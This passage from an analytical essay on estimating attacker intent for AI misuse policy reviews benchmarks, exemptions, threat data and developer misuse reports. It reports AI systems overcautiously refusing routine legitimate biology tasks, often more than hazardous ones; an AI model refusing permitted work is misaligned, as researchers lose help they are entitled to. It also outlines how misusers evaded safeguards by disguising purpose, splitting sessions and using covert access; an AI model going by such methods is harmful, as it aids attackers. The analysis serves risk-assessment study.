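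### When nobody has data on intent

The last argument is that little is known about intent. Few people have ever tried to start an epidemic, and those who think about it rarely tell researchers, so any low estimate of intent is partly a guess. If that guess is wrong, many people could die. On this view, the cautious course is to assume maximum intent until somebody produces evidence for a lower figure.

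An unknown probability is not necessarily high. Sunstein uses the term Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He imagines drawing one ball from an urn of 250. You win $1,000 if it is blue and lose $1,000 if it is green, and nobody will tell you how many there are of each. Not knowing the numbers isn't evidence that most of the balls are green, or that half of them are. Sunstein rejects the old principle that people who lack information should treat all possibilities as equally likely.

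Ignorance about intent is also only partial. Attacks are infrequent, which puts an upper limit on how common the intent to attack is, though the range below that limit is wide. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks it is much more common in regulation than pure uncertainty.

Even complete ignorance wouldn't always justify assuming the worst. In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology brings $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, and nobody can assign probabilities to either. An official who followed maximin would ban it, although society could easily absorb the loss. Sunstein therefore asks how bad the worst case is compared with the alternatives and what the precaution would give up. Regulators can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. So the case for caution rests on how severe the harm is and how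 little must be given up to prevent it, and not knowing the probabilities adds little to that case.

If not knowing the probability of a catastrophe were enough reason to assume the worst, it would also justify too many precautions. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser but still serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. After paying to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, the society might have no money left for the likely hazards. Similarly, a developer can think of far more catastrophic misuses than it has staff to guard against.

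Assessors may also lack evidence about intent partly because they have chosen not to look for it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) observed that assessments of bioterrorism had historically emphasized vulnerabilities and worst-case scenarios, and had usually given little or no consideration to what was likely or known about actual adversaries. Assessors who never look for evidence about intent can't reasonably cite the lack of it as a reason to assume maximum motivation.

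One can be cautious without treating the worst as certain. Brown and Cox suggest listing the probabilities that fit what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the lowest maximum expected loss across the list. In their example, an attacker must choose between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one attack, or to 200,000 for both.

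The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack will work, and the defender doesn't know how much the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker can't learn anything in advance | Attacker can test B only | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
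| Protect against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender were sure that the attacker couldn't learn anything, concentrating on B would be best. Otherwise, protecting against both is safer because the expected deaths never exceed 144,000. This choice doesn't assume that the attacker will certainly choose A or certainly choose B.

The example assumes that an attacker exists, but an assessor could apply the same method to a range of estimates of how common the intent to attack is. The result would be cautious and would respond to evidence, since each estimate the assessor rules out narrows the range. To choose the range, the assessor has to know something about the people who might attack.

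## What over-restriction costs and where it misdirects effort

Critics of assuming worst-case motivation make two complaints. One is that it leads developers to restrict too much, so that biologists and security engineers can't get help with ordinary work. The other is that it draws attention to the wrong threats, because most of the attackers police deal with have little in common with one who always wants the gravest harm. Addressing the first complaint would mean loosening some restrictions, while addressing the second might mean adding new ones, for example to prevent ordinary bombings.

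### How often models refuse legitimate research

In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues gave AI agents 61 routine tasks based on published life-science research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

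The main cause seems to have been wording. One routine task was a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which a team developing an antivenom might need, and the word "toxin" could set off a filter. One hazardous task was a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the sequence in an attached file showed that the protein was toxic. Most refusals came from filters that the provider runs separately from the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

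Wintermute and colleagues point out that a developer who refuses routine tasks is stricter than the peer-reviewed journals that published the methods. They still don't think an ideal system would accept every routine task, since some of this research could help an attacker.

The nonprofit SecureBio found far fewer refusals in *BioTIER* (2026), for which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues put 144 harmless biology questions to 52 models. Most of the models answered more than 98% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 76.3%, and most of the questions it wrongly refused were close to dangerous subjects.

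One reason for the difference is that SecureBio asked single questions, whereas an agent's task has many steps and a refusal at any of them can end it. If a filter blocks 2% of steps at random, a task with 20 steps fails about a third of the time. The two groups also classify requests differently. SecureBio has a separate set of 149 questions about dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses. It thinks models should answer these only for verified researchers, so the benchmark counts refusals as correct, but a virologist without special access would count them as refusals to help with everyday work.

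Refusing more often doesn't necessarily mean catching more misuse. For *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differ only in their target, which is a human protein in the first, a protein from a dangerous microbe in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen in the third. The refusal rates of 19 models on these same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

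Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells the targets apart by subtracting the share of harmless requests it refuses from the share of the riskiest requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors and was no better at catching the riskiest requests, so its additional refusals fell on people with safer projects.

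Some researchers have complained publicly about over-restriction. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who called the daily experience of using frontier AI in May 2026 "one of frustration". Boyle helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, so he is not a neutral source. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern about vaccine design and the question of whether a model could deduce that a user means well. A model often can't tell from the text alone, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may ask the same question.

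None of these sources estimates the value of the lost work. A researcher who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, switch to another model or drop the project, and the loss differs greatly between these cases. A break-even calculation therefore can't simply use the refusal rate as a measure of the loss from a restriction.

### Exemptions for people the developer knows

Developers have responded by finding out who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), one major life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block dangerous biology, and a few hundred users elsewhere also have exemptions. Anthropic vets applicants by hand, and since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees of large organisations who can show a need, rather than the whole organisation. It also serves models without these classifiers to any number of authorised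 users on classified US government networks.

Security engineers have the same problem as biologists, since a request to find a flaw in a program can look the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5.

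OpenAI has a comparable scheme for biology. Organisations apply by describing themselves and what they want to do, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The company also uses trusted access for a specialised life sciences model, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*.

Schemes that limit access to approved users suit a pharmaceutical company much better than a student or a small laboratory abroad. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use the model at launch. A report by IntuitionLabs describes Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists as invite-only.

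An exemption also involves a judgement about intent. Granting one makes sense only if attackers are rare among the people Anthropic vets, though Anthropic doesn't present its exemptions this way. An assessor who assumed that every large group of skilled people contains a determined attacker would have to assume there was one among the 10,000 exempt users, and could hardly approve the exemptions. At Righetti's central estimate for biology PhDs, 0.3 attempts per million people a year, a group of 10,000 would produce one attempt every 333 years, or one every 33 years at the top of his range.

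Vetting can confirm where people work and what they work on, but not what they intend. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and someone with that job would probably have qualified for an exemption. An attacker could also steal a trusted customer's access key. Anthropic thinks it unlikely but not implausible that someone will abuse an exemption, and expects to grant more exemptions over time.

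Verified access can still resolve some disagreements between the two kinds of assessor. In the earlier example, a restriction on specialists cost $100 million a year and, weighted by intent, prevented $24 million of harm. If exemptions reduced the cost to $15 million without helping attackers, the restriction would be worthwhile under either assumption. But if half of the would-be attackers also obtained exemptions, it would prevent only $12 million of harm, and the assessor who weights by intent would reject it again. The scheme therefore has to exempt legitimate specialists at a much higher rate than would-be attackers.

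### How caution multiplies

Restrictions can become stricter than anyone intended when each stage of an assessment adds its own margin of safety. One team estimates what the attacker can do, another estimates the harm, and a third decides which topics the filter should cover. Each may err on the side of caution without knowing how much margin the others have already added.

Suppose the estimated harm is the product of four uncertain quantities, and each has a 5% chance of being more than three times its best estimate. An assessor who triples all four gets a result 81 times the best estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the true figure has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being that high. The assessor needed only nine times the best estimate to keep the chance of underestimating the total at 5%.

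Some upward adjustment is still correct because errors of this kind can raise the total by much more than they can lower it. As a result, the average in this example is about 2.4 times the best estimate. One margin on the final result is enough to account for this, so it is a mistake to apply a margin four times.

The assumption of a determined attacker can add a much larger factor. Among the specialists in the earlier example, it overstated the number of attempts 333-fold. Combined with the other four margins, that would put estimated harm at about 27,000 times the best estimate. Among the novices, it understated the number of attempts fivefold, which would partly offset the other margins and leave the estimate about 16 times too high. An assessor who doesn't track these factors separately can't tell how cautious the final figure is.

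Anthropic's biology safeguards build in caution at several stages. In one trial, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. That was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still applied stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them.

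Since then, it has required the same safeguards for all models with similar or greater general capabilities, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models. It describes its refusal lines as "quite broad". It expects amateurs to need weeks or months of help, but designs the classifiers to block brief exchanges too.

Each decision is defensible, and later models are more capable. Together, though, the decisions can lead a filter to block a scientist's short question on a neighbouring topic partly because a trial of an older model was inconclusive.

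None of these decisions depends on how many people would attack. Anthropic argues that a biological attack could do enough damage to make the expected harm substantial even if attempts are relatively rare. It gives no attempt rate in that argument, so outsiders can't check how much caution the argument adds.

### Crude filters and assumptions about attackers

A filter's precision affects how many people other than attackers it stops. If it could identify attackers perfectly, it would stop no one else, however many attackers the developer assumed. The assumption about motivation affects which subjects the developer restricts and how many missed attacks it will tolerate.

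Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that an imprecise classifier can cause most of the refusals. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic began with a very broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while work on the safeguards continued. When the classifier blocked a request, a less capable model answered instead. IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by roughly 85%. If Anthropic did not change its assumptions about attackers at the same time, most of the earlier diversions were due to the classifier's imprecision. The assumptions still mattered, since a company that thought attackers were extremely rare might have launched with a narrower classifier and accepted that some harmful requests would get through.

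Gemini 3.1 Pro is another example. Between May and July 2026, it went from refusing 45.5% of SecureBio's restricted questions to refusing 73.5%, but it answered almost as many harmless questions as before. Google could evidently make the model more cautious about dangerous subjects without making it much less helpful to everyone else.

A better filter can't distinguish a scientist from an attacker when both would send the same request. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study it. Anthropic said that intent was difficult to determine and that it would need information about accounts and institutions to verify users. When a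 developer can't get that information, it has to weigh the lost research against the possible harm, and the number of attackers matters.

The benefit of a restriction also depends on what else an attacker can use. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 questions that SecureBio thinks models should refuse to answer for the public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strictest closed models offer little practical security if highly capable and permissive open models are freely available. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate enough to help, and a weaker model may give worse advice.

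A determined attacker would probably switch models after a refusal, but a scientist whose employer has approved only one model may not be able to. A strict restriction can therefore mainly stop people who follow the rules, so an assessor who assumes the attacker will take the best available route should sometimes favour a looser one.

### Guns, explosives and the gravest aim

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complains that assuming attackers want the gravest harm misdirects effort. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, he argues that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction while terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives.

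Some attackers have already used AI for conventional attacks. Police called the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The Islamic State group has given its supporters a guide to AI tools, and its members have asked AI for help with homemade bombs.

Brobst expects such help to matter because technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons attacks fail. The Oklahoma City bombers, who had learned from military training and weapons manuals, killed 168 people with a bomb weighing thousands of pounds. The Boston Marathon bombers followed instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine, made much smaller devices and killed five. The two attacks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how many more people a bomber would kill with a chatbot's help.

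Critics of security policy made similar objections long before these models existed. The sociologist Frank Furedi calls the habit "possibilistic" thinking, in which people ask what could go wrong instead of what probably will. Bruce Schneier argues that worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis, and that it can justify a policy or its opposite, since one can usually imagine a disaster either way.

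Mueller and Stewart estimated that the increase in US domestic security spending after 2001 would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, to be worth its cost. The estimate is for attacks on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 that would otherwise have succeeded.

Terrorists have also tended to choose cheap, simple and reliable tools. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a Swiss timer designed to remind motorists about their parking meters. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. During years of official warnings about cyberterrorism, attackers have killed people with knives and vehicles, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

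Preparing for hypothetical catastrophes uses money and attention that governments could spend on other counterterrorism work, or on defending against cyberattacks by criminals and hostile states. It can also lead to more such preparation, because a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call this process an "availability cascade". The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

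Even if most terrorists prefer bombs, epidemics may deserve more effort, because one epidemic could kill more people than many years of bombings. By Righetti's central estimates, an AI system that coaches people through the work adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year from deliberate epidemics. If terrorists killed 8,000 people a year with conventional weapons and help from AI raised this by half, that would add 4,000 deaths, a third as many. But if the intent to start an epidemic were ten times rarer, at the bottom of Righetti's range, AI would add only 1,200 expected deaths from epidemics, and conventional attacks would be the larger concern.

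Even if epidemics are the greater danger, a company should assign its next hire to the work where they would prevent the most harm. A company with fifty biosecurity specialists and nobody who understands explosives might do better to hire an explosives specialist than a fifty-first biosecurity specialist. Brobst's evidence supports this rebalancing better than it supports treating the two threats as equally important.

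Anthropic, at least, has begun to study conventional weapons. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on September 10, models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. They had twelve launches per trial in which to improve it. The table gives the share of launches that hit the target:

| Model | Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | Same vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
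|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. In a separate test, Mythos Preview estimated where outdoor photographs had been taken, with a median error of 37 km. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online geography game, have a median error of 151 km on a similar task with different images.

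The drone tests were simulations, and Anthropic did not measure uplift directly. But its investigators had already found people using Claude to develop weapons, so it knew that some people wanted this kind of help. That evidence of what attackers were trying to do led the company to add classifiers to block such requests, which is close to what Brobst recommends. Drone guidance is, however, quite different from the homemade bombs and captured guns in Brobst's article.

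Some of Brobst's remedies would also create new refusals. One would strengthen safeguards against translating technical manuals for conventional weapons. Brobst imagines militants in Africa who capture a Russian heavy machine gun and use AI to translate its manual into Bambara, a West African language. Mine-clearance teams and military historians might need the same translation. A developer would have to verify them or estimate how many of the people who ask are militants.

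## Who holds evidence about intent

Any estimate of how common harmful intent is depends on evidence from someone who has encountered it. Police and intelligence services investigate suspects, AI developers can read what people ask their models, and academic researchers collect the attacks and plots that become public. Experts base their judgements on some mixture of these sources. Each group sees only some of the people who would attempt harm, and most have a stake in whether the estimate is high or low.

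### Figures from MI5

In his annual speech on threats to the country on October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said that MI5 had caught terrorists "seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies". Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, reports that the misuse he worries about most, using AI to develop biological weapons, has not happened yet.

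The speech is good evidence that some terrorists want AI's help, but these reports of it don't cover how many MI5 had caught, how skilled they were, or whether AI made any difference to them. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes his concern that "comparatively low sophistication actors" could become more capable if governments don't put effective guardrails in place. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told the Guardian that states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies expertise that people already have. These two concerns would lead a developer to restrict different skill tiers, and neither comes with numbers.

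McCallum's earlier speeches did include numbers. In 2024 he said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage attack plots since 2017 (techUK, *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update*, 2024). In 2025 he gave a figure of 19 since the start of 2020 (Counter Terror Business, *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*). If MI5 counted the same way both times, at most 19 of the 43 plots date from 2020 or later, so at least 24 date from 2017 to 2019. The rate would then have fallen from at least eight a year to about three.

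In the same 2025 speech, however, McCallum described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations. An assessor would conclude that fewer people wanted to attack if they looked at disrupted plots, but that more did if they looked at investigations. Both figures also depend on how the police work. If officers arrest suspects earlier, for instance, fewer plots reach a late stage.

Nineteen plots in nearly six years, in a country with about 55 million adults, is roughly 0.06 plots per million adults a year. The true rate of attempts is higher, because this figure leaves out attacks that succeeded, plots police stopped early, and people MI5 never noticed. The figure also covers every kind of weapon, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would try to start an epidemic.

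CNN also quotes McCallum as saying that a terrorist attack is "highly likely". British intelligence analysts use this phrase for a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, but an assessor can't convert it into a rate without knowing the period. If attacks occur independently, an 80% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of 1.6 attacks over the period. That would be 1.6 a year if McCallum meant a year, or about 19 a year if he meant a month.

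Caseloads also provide little information about skill. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* notes that the 2026 speech mentioned a 13-year-old whom MI5 was investigating. A child with violent plans and a trained chemist would each add one suspect to the total, although they belong in very different skill tiers.

MI5 probably misses some of the people who matter most to a misuse assessment. Its investigations now mostly concern individuals and small groups, according to the 2025 speech. People who plan alone send fewer messages for MI5 to intercept and have no accomplices who might inform on them. MI5 also has an incentive to report many disrupted plots, because a long list shows that it does its job well and its funding and legal powers depend on ministers taking threats seriously. The figure of 43 could still be right, but the public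 can't check it.

### What stays classified

An assessor estimating intent for biological attacks would want to know how many people MI5 has investigated for seeking a pathogen, what training they had, how long they kept trying, and why they stopped. MI5 has good reason not to publish this, because details of a failed plot could expose an informant or a surveillance method, or show the next attacker what to avoid.

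Without these details, even a clear public statement can be ambiguous. McCallum's remark that AI-assisted biological weapons haven't happened yet would be true if nobody had ever tried to make one, or if 20 people had tried and all had failed in the laboratory. In the first case, a more capable AI system might add little risk because hardly anyone would use it to make a weapon. In the second, it might help several of those people succeed and cause epidemics.

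Giving a developer's staff security clearances would solve only part of the problem. They could use classified files to choose a better estimate, but they couldn't cite that evidence in a published assessment. Outside reviewers would have to trust the estimate of a company that may want to release the model.

### Requests that developers can read

A developer can see requests from people the police have never heard of, often well before any attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, biological research and weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so the report's six operations involving conventional weapons and five involving biology don't show which kind is more common.

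These records are particularly useful for judging how determined a user is. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, so the group hid its purpose and split the work across separate sessions. When a test launch apparently failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

In another case, Anthropic shut down a platform that gave life scientists covert access to its models in countries where it offers no service. The operator regained access within days. Clymer and colleagues would count the time an attacker loses to a ban as part of the safeguards' protection, and here that loss was very small.

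Neither case reveals much about a lone novice. Someone who gives up after one refusal is less likely to attract an investigation, so a developer's case files probably overrepresent persistent people, much as records of terrorist plots do.

### Five biological cases

The five biological cases show how hard it can be to establish intent, even for a company that can read thousands of a user's messages:

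| Research | Reason for concern | Possible benefit | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Planned at a military research institute | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Could create a virus capable of causing a pandemic | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | Confined the user to weaker models |
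| Finding the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | The same knowledge could help someone enhance a virus | Weakened viruses | Allowed Claude to draft a whole grant application |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules | Some of the molecules could cause paralysis | Painkillers and antidepressants | Mostly let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | The user asked Claude to keep progress reports vague | New medicines | Mostly let the work proceed |

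Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts, but the users had all evaded its limits on where people may use its models, and evasion is much easier to establish than motive. It gives no other reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases.

Reading more messages might not have settled the question, because the person typing may not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Intent prevalence is a share of people, so it poorly fits a programme where the scientists have the skill but only a few officials have the intent.

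Anthropic also points out that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, since more capable ones can make their work look harmless. A developer's records may therefore mislead it about which tier contains more would-be attackers. Suppose it detects half of the novices who intend harm but only 5% of the specialists who do, and finds 50 novices and five specialists. The novices would appear ten times as numerous, even though each tier contains 100 people who intend harm.

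The company came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company doesn't report how many of the rest it considered dangerous. Because the search started from institutions already under suspicion, the result doesn't apply to scientists in general.

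### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published a much larger set of cases on cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what the users did to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They found that 560 users developed malware, while only 54 used the model to move between computers inside a victim's network.

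A technique shows how somebody works but often not what they want to achieve, because the same malware can be used for extortion, espionage or sabotage. The figures are therefore better evidence of the help people want than of the harm they intend.

Guru and colleagues also give each user an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. It adds together the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm they requested, and the actual or potential damage, whereas the traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence.

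They chose addition so that a case would still get attention if one part was missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, so multiplying intent by the other parts would give zero, even though the model has provided something dangerous. With invented scores of 0, 90 and 60 out of 100, the average is 50 and the product is zero.

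That is a sensible way to decide which cases to investigate first, but it also means that a high score doesn't establish intent. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, either. An assessor who counted every user above some score as a would-be attacker would include people like the careless experimenter.

The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that more dangerous use is growing, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The share would also rise if investigators simply found fewer users with lower scores. For example, if they found 100 users with at least a medium score in each half, but 200 others in the first half and 79 in the second, the share would go from 33% to 56%.

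Guru and colleagues selected these 832 accounts from a larger number that Anthropic had banned, choosing the ones with enough detail to identify techniques. This probably favours people who left long records of technical work. About 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Among people who had already misused the model, technical skill was a poor guide to how dangerous the misuse was. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so it explained about 8% of the variation. An assessor who sorts attackers only by skill tier could miss much of the difference between them.

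### From banned accounts to people with intent

Even a complete list of bans would not give the number of people who intend harm. The two are related roughly as follows:

*banned accounts = people with intent × share who use the system × accounts per person × share of accounts detected + banned accounts of people without harmful intent*

Very different numbers of attackers can therefore produce the same number of bans. Both columns of this invented example end with 800:

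| | Few attackers, good detection | Many attackers, poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 400 | 40,000 |
| Share who use the system | 50% | 20% |
| Accounts per person | 5 | 1 |
| Share of accounts detected | 70% | 10% |
| Attackers' accounts banned | 700 | 800 |
| Other accounts banned | 100 | 0 |
| Total bans | 800 | 800 |

Anthropic's cases suggest that each of these factors varies a lot. A Chinese researcher working on software to suppress air defences ran a private model alongside Claude, and Anthropic couldn't see what that model did. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A Russian team developing attack drones used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. An extortionist spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a victim, so the misuse would have appeared under the victim's name. The covert platform for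 life scientists used a service that doesn't retain conversations, so Anthropic had much less to investigate.

The definitions of an attempt used by Righetti and by Clymer and colleagues require weeks of work. Some banned users wouldn't meet them, because asking a chatbot a harmful question takes only a minute. To calculate intent prevalence, an assessor would also have to divide the number of attackers in each skill tier by the number of people in that tier, including those who have never used the model.

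An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Would-be attackers may have lacked access, met stronger safeguards, or escaped detection.

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. In October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks, and that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. Adding its figures to Anthropic's would make little sense because a network can include many people and accounts, the same attackers may use both companies' models, and each company decides for itself what to report publicly.

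Developers also have a stake in what these reports show. Evidence of misuse can embarrass a company and lead to restrictions on its products, but it can also support policies the company favours. Anthropic uses its cases to argue for verified access to advanced biology and for keeping records of users' conversations. In the same report, it accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. These interests are a good reason for someone outside the company to examine how Anthropic selected its cases, though they don't show that the cases are inaccurate.

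### Plots that reach a database

Academic researchers have less at stake in whether a figure is high or low, and outsiders can check their work. The START research centre at the University of Maryland maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Its researchers rely on public sources, mainly news reports.

The database includes failed attacks only if the attackers had set out to carry them out. It therefore omits plots that police stop while the suspects are still buying materials, which may well describe many of the 43 that McCallum mentioned. This makes sense for a record of attacks, but an assessor estimating intent would also want to include the people arrested early.

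START has a separate database on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers attempts by non-state groups to acquire them as well as plots that never led to an attack. It is closer to what an assessor of biological misuse needs, but there are so few relevant cases that Righetti had to rely on indirect estimates.

Neither database includes people who gave up before anyone noticed or people whose cases remain secret. Even a successful attack can go unrecognised. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed food handlers, and the cause became public only a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers. If he had kept quiet, researchers today might classify one of the largest biological attacks in US history as food poisoning.

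Observers can also overestimate intent. Someone who boasts online about making a weapon may never have intended to make one, and police or reporters may describe a crude attempt to extract poison from castor beans as a biological weapons plot. Researchers can grade how credible each case is, but they usually have no access to the suspects or the police files.

### Asking experts

When there are so few cases, assessors often turn to experts. In 2015 Crystal Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi study in *Science*. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Boddie's team asked 59 specialists how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years. The average answer was a little under 60%, but the answers ranged across almost the whole scale.

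Estimates this far apart give an assessor very little guidance. If attacks occur independently, a 1% chance over ten years means about one attack every thousand years, and a 99% chance means about one every two years. Averaging the two experts' estimates gives 50%, or about one attack every 14 years, which neither expert believes.

Those ten years have passed without a publicly known large-scale biological attack. The experts who gave low probabilities were closer to the outcome, but one decade can't show who was right. Even if the true probability was 60%, there was a 40% chance of no attack.

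In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, published a more specific survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey covered human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain abilities, such as matching a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems.

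Both studies asked about outcomes, which depend on how many people try and how likely each attempt is to succeed. An annual risk of 0.3% could mean three attempts a year with a 0.1% chance each, or one attempt every ten years with a 3% chance. The rise to 1.5% could come from greater uplift, more attempts or both. A developer can test its model's effect on the chance of success, so it would learn more from experts who estimated the number of attempts separately, as some did in Righetti's survey and in the SaferAI study.

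Experts' answers aren't independent evidence either. Most experts know the same few historical cases, so 59 answers provide much less evidence than 59 separate observations would. Some may also have seen classified files, which could improve their answers, but they can't explain how. Many work in biosecurity and have built careers on the view that the threat is serious. This is hard to avoid because people who consider the threat negligible rarely specialise in it.

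### Putting the records together

Developers and police could learn much more by comparing their records than by publishing them separately. Suppose police identify, by their own methods, 20 attackers who all used a particular model to plan their attacks. If the developer had already flagged five of the 20, it detects about a quarter of such people. If it has flagged 100 people in total, there are probably around 400 such people.

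This works only if the police found their suspects without the developer's help, because tips from the developer would make its detection look better than it is. Careless people are also easier for both to catch. The people neither has noticed may be more skilled, in which case the real number would be above 400. For biological attacks, the police might have no suspects to compare.

Britain now has an organisation that could attempt this. In his October speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with help from specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Crime Agency and the AI Security Institute. Constantin quotes him as saying the centre's task is to "separate the bluster from the realities". He also said it would give the government "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

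A single official estimate, though convenient, could hide useful disagreement. If one department thought one biologist in a million would attempt an attack and another thought one in 100 million, a developer would be better off knowing both figures than a compromise between them. To make a good estimate, the centre would also need developers' records, including how many attackers they fail to detect.

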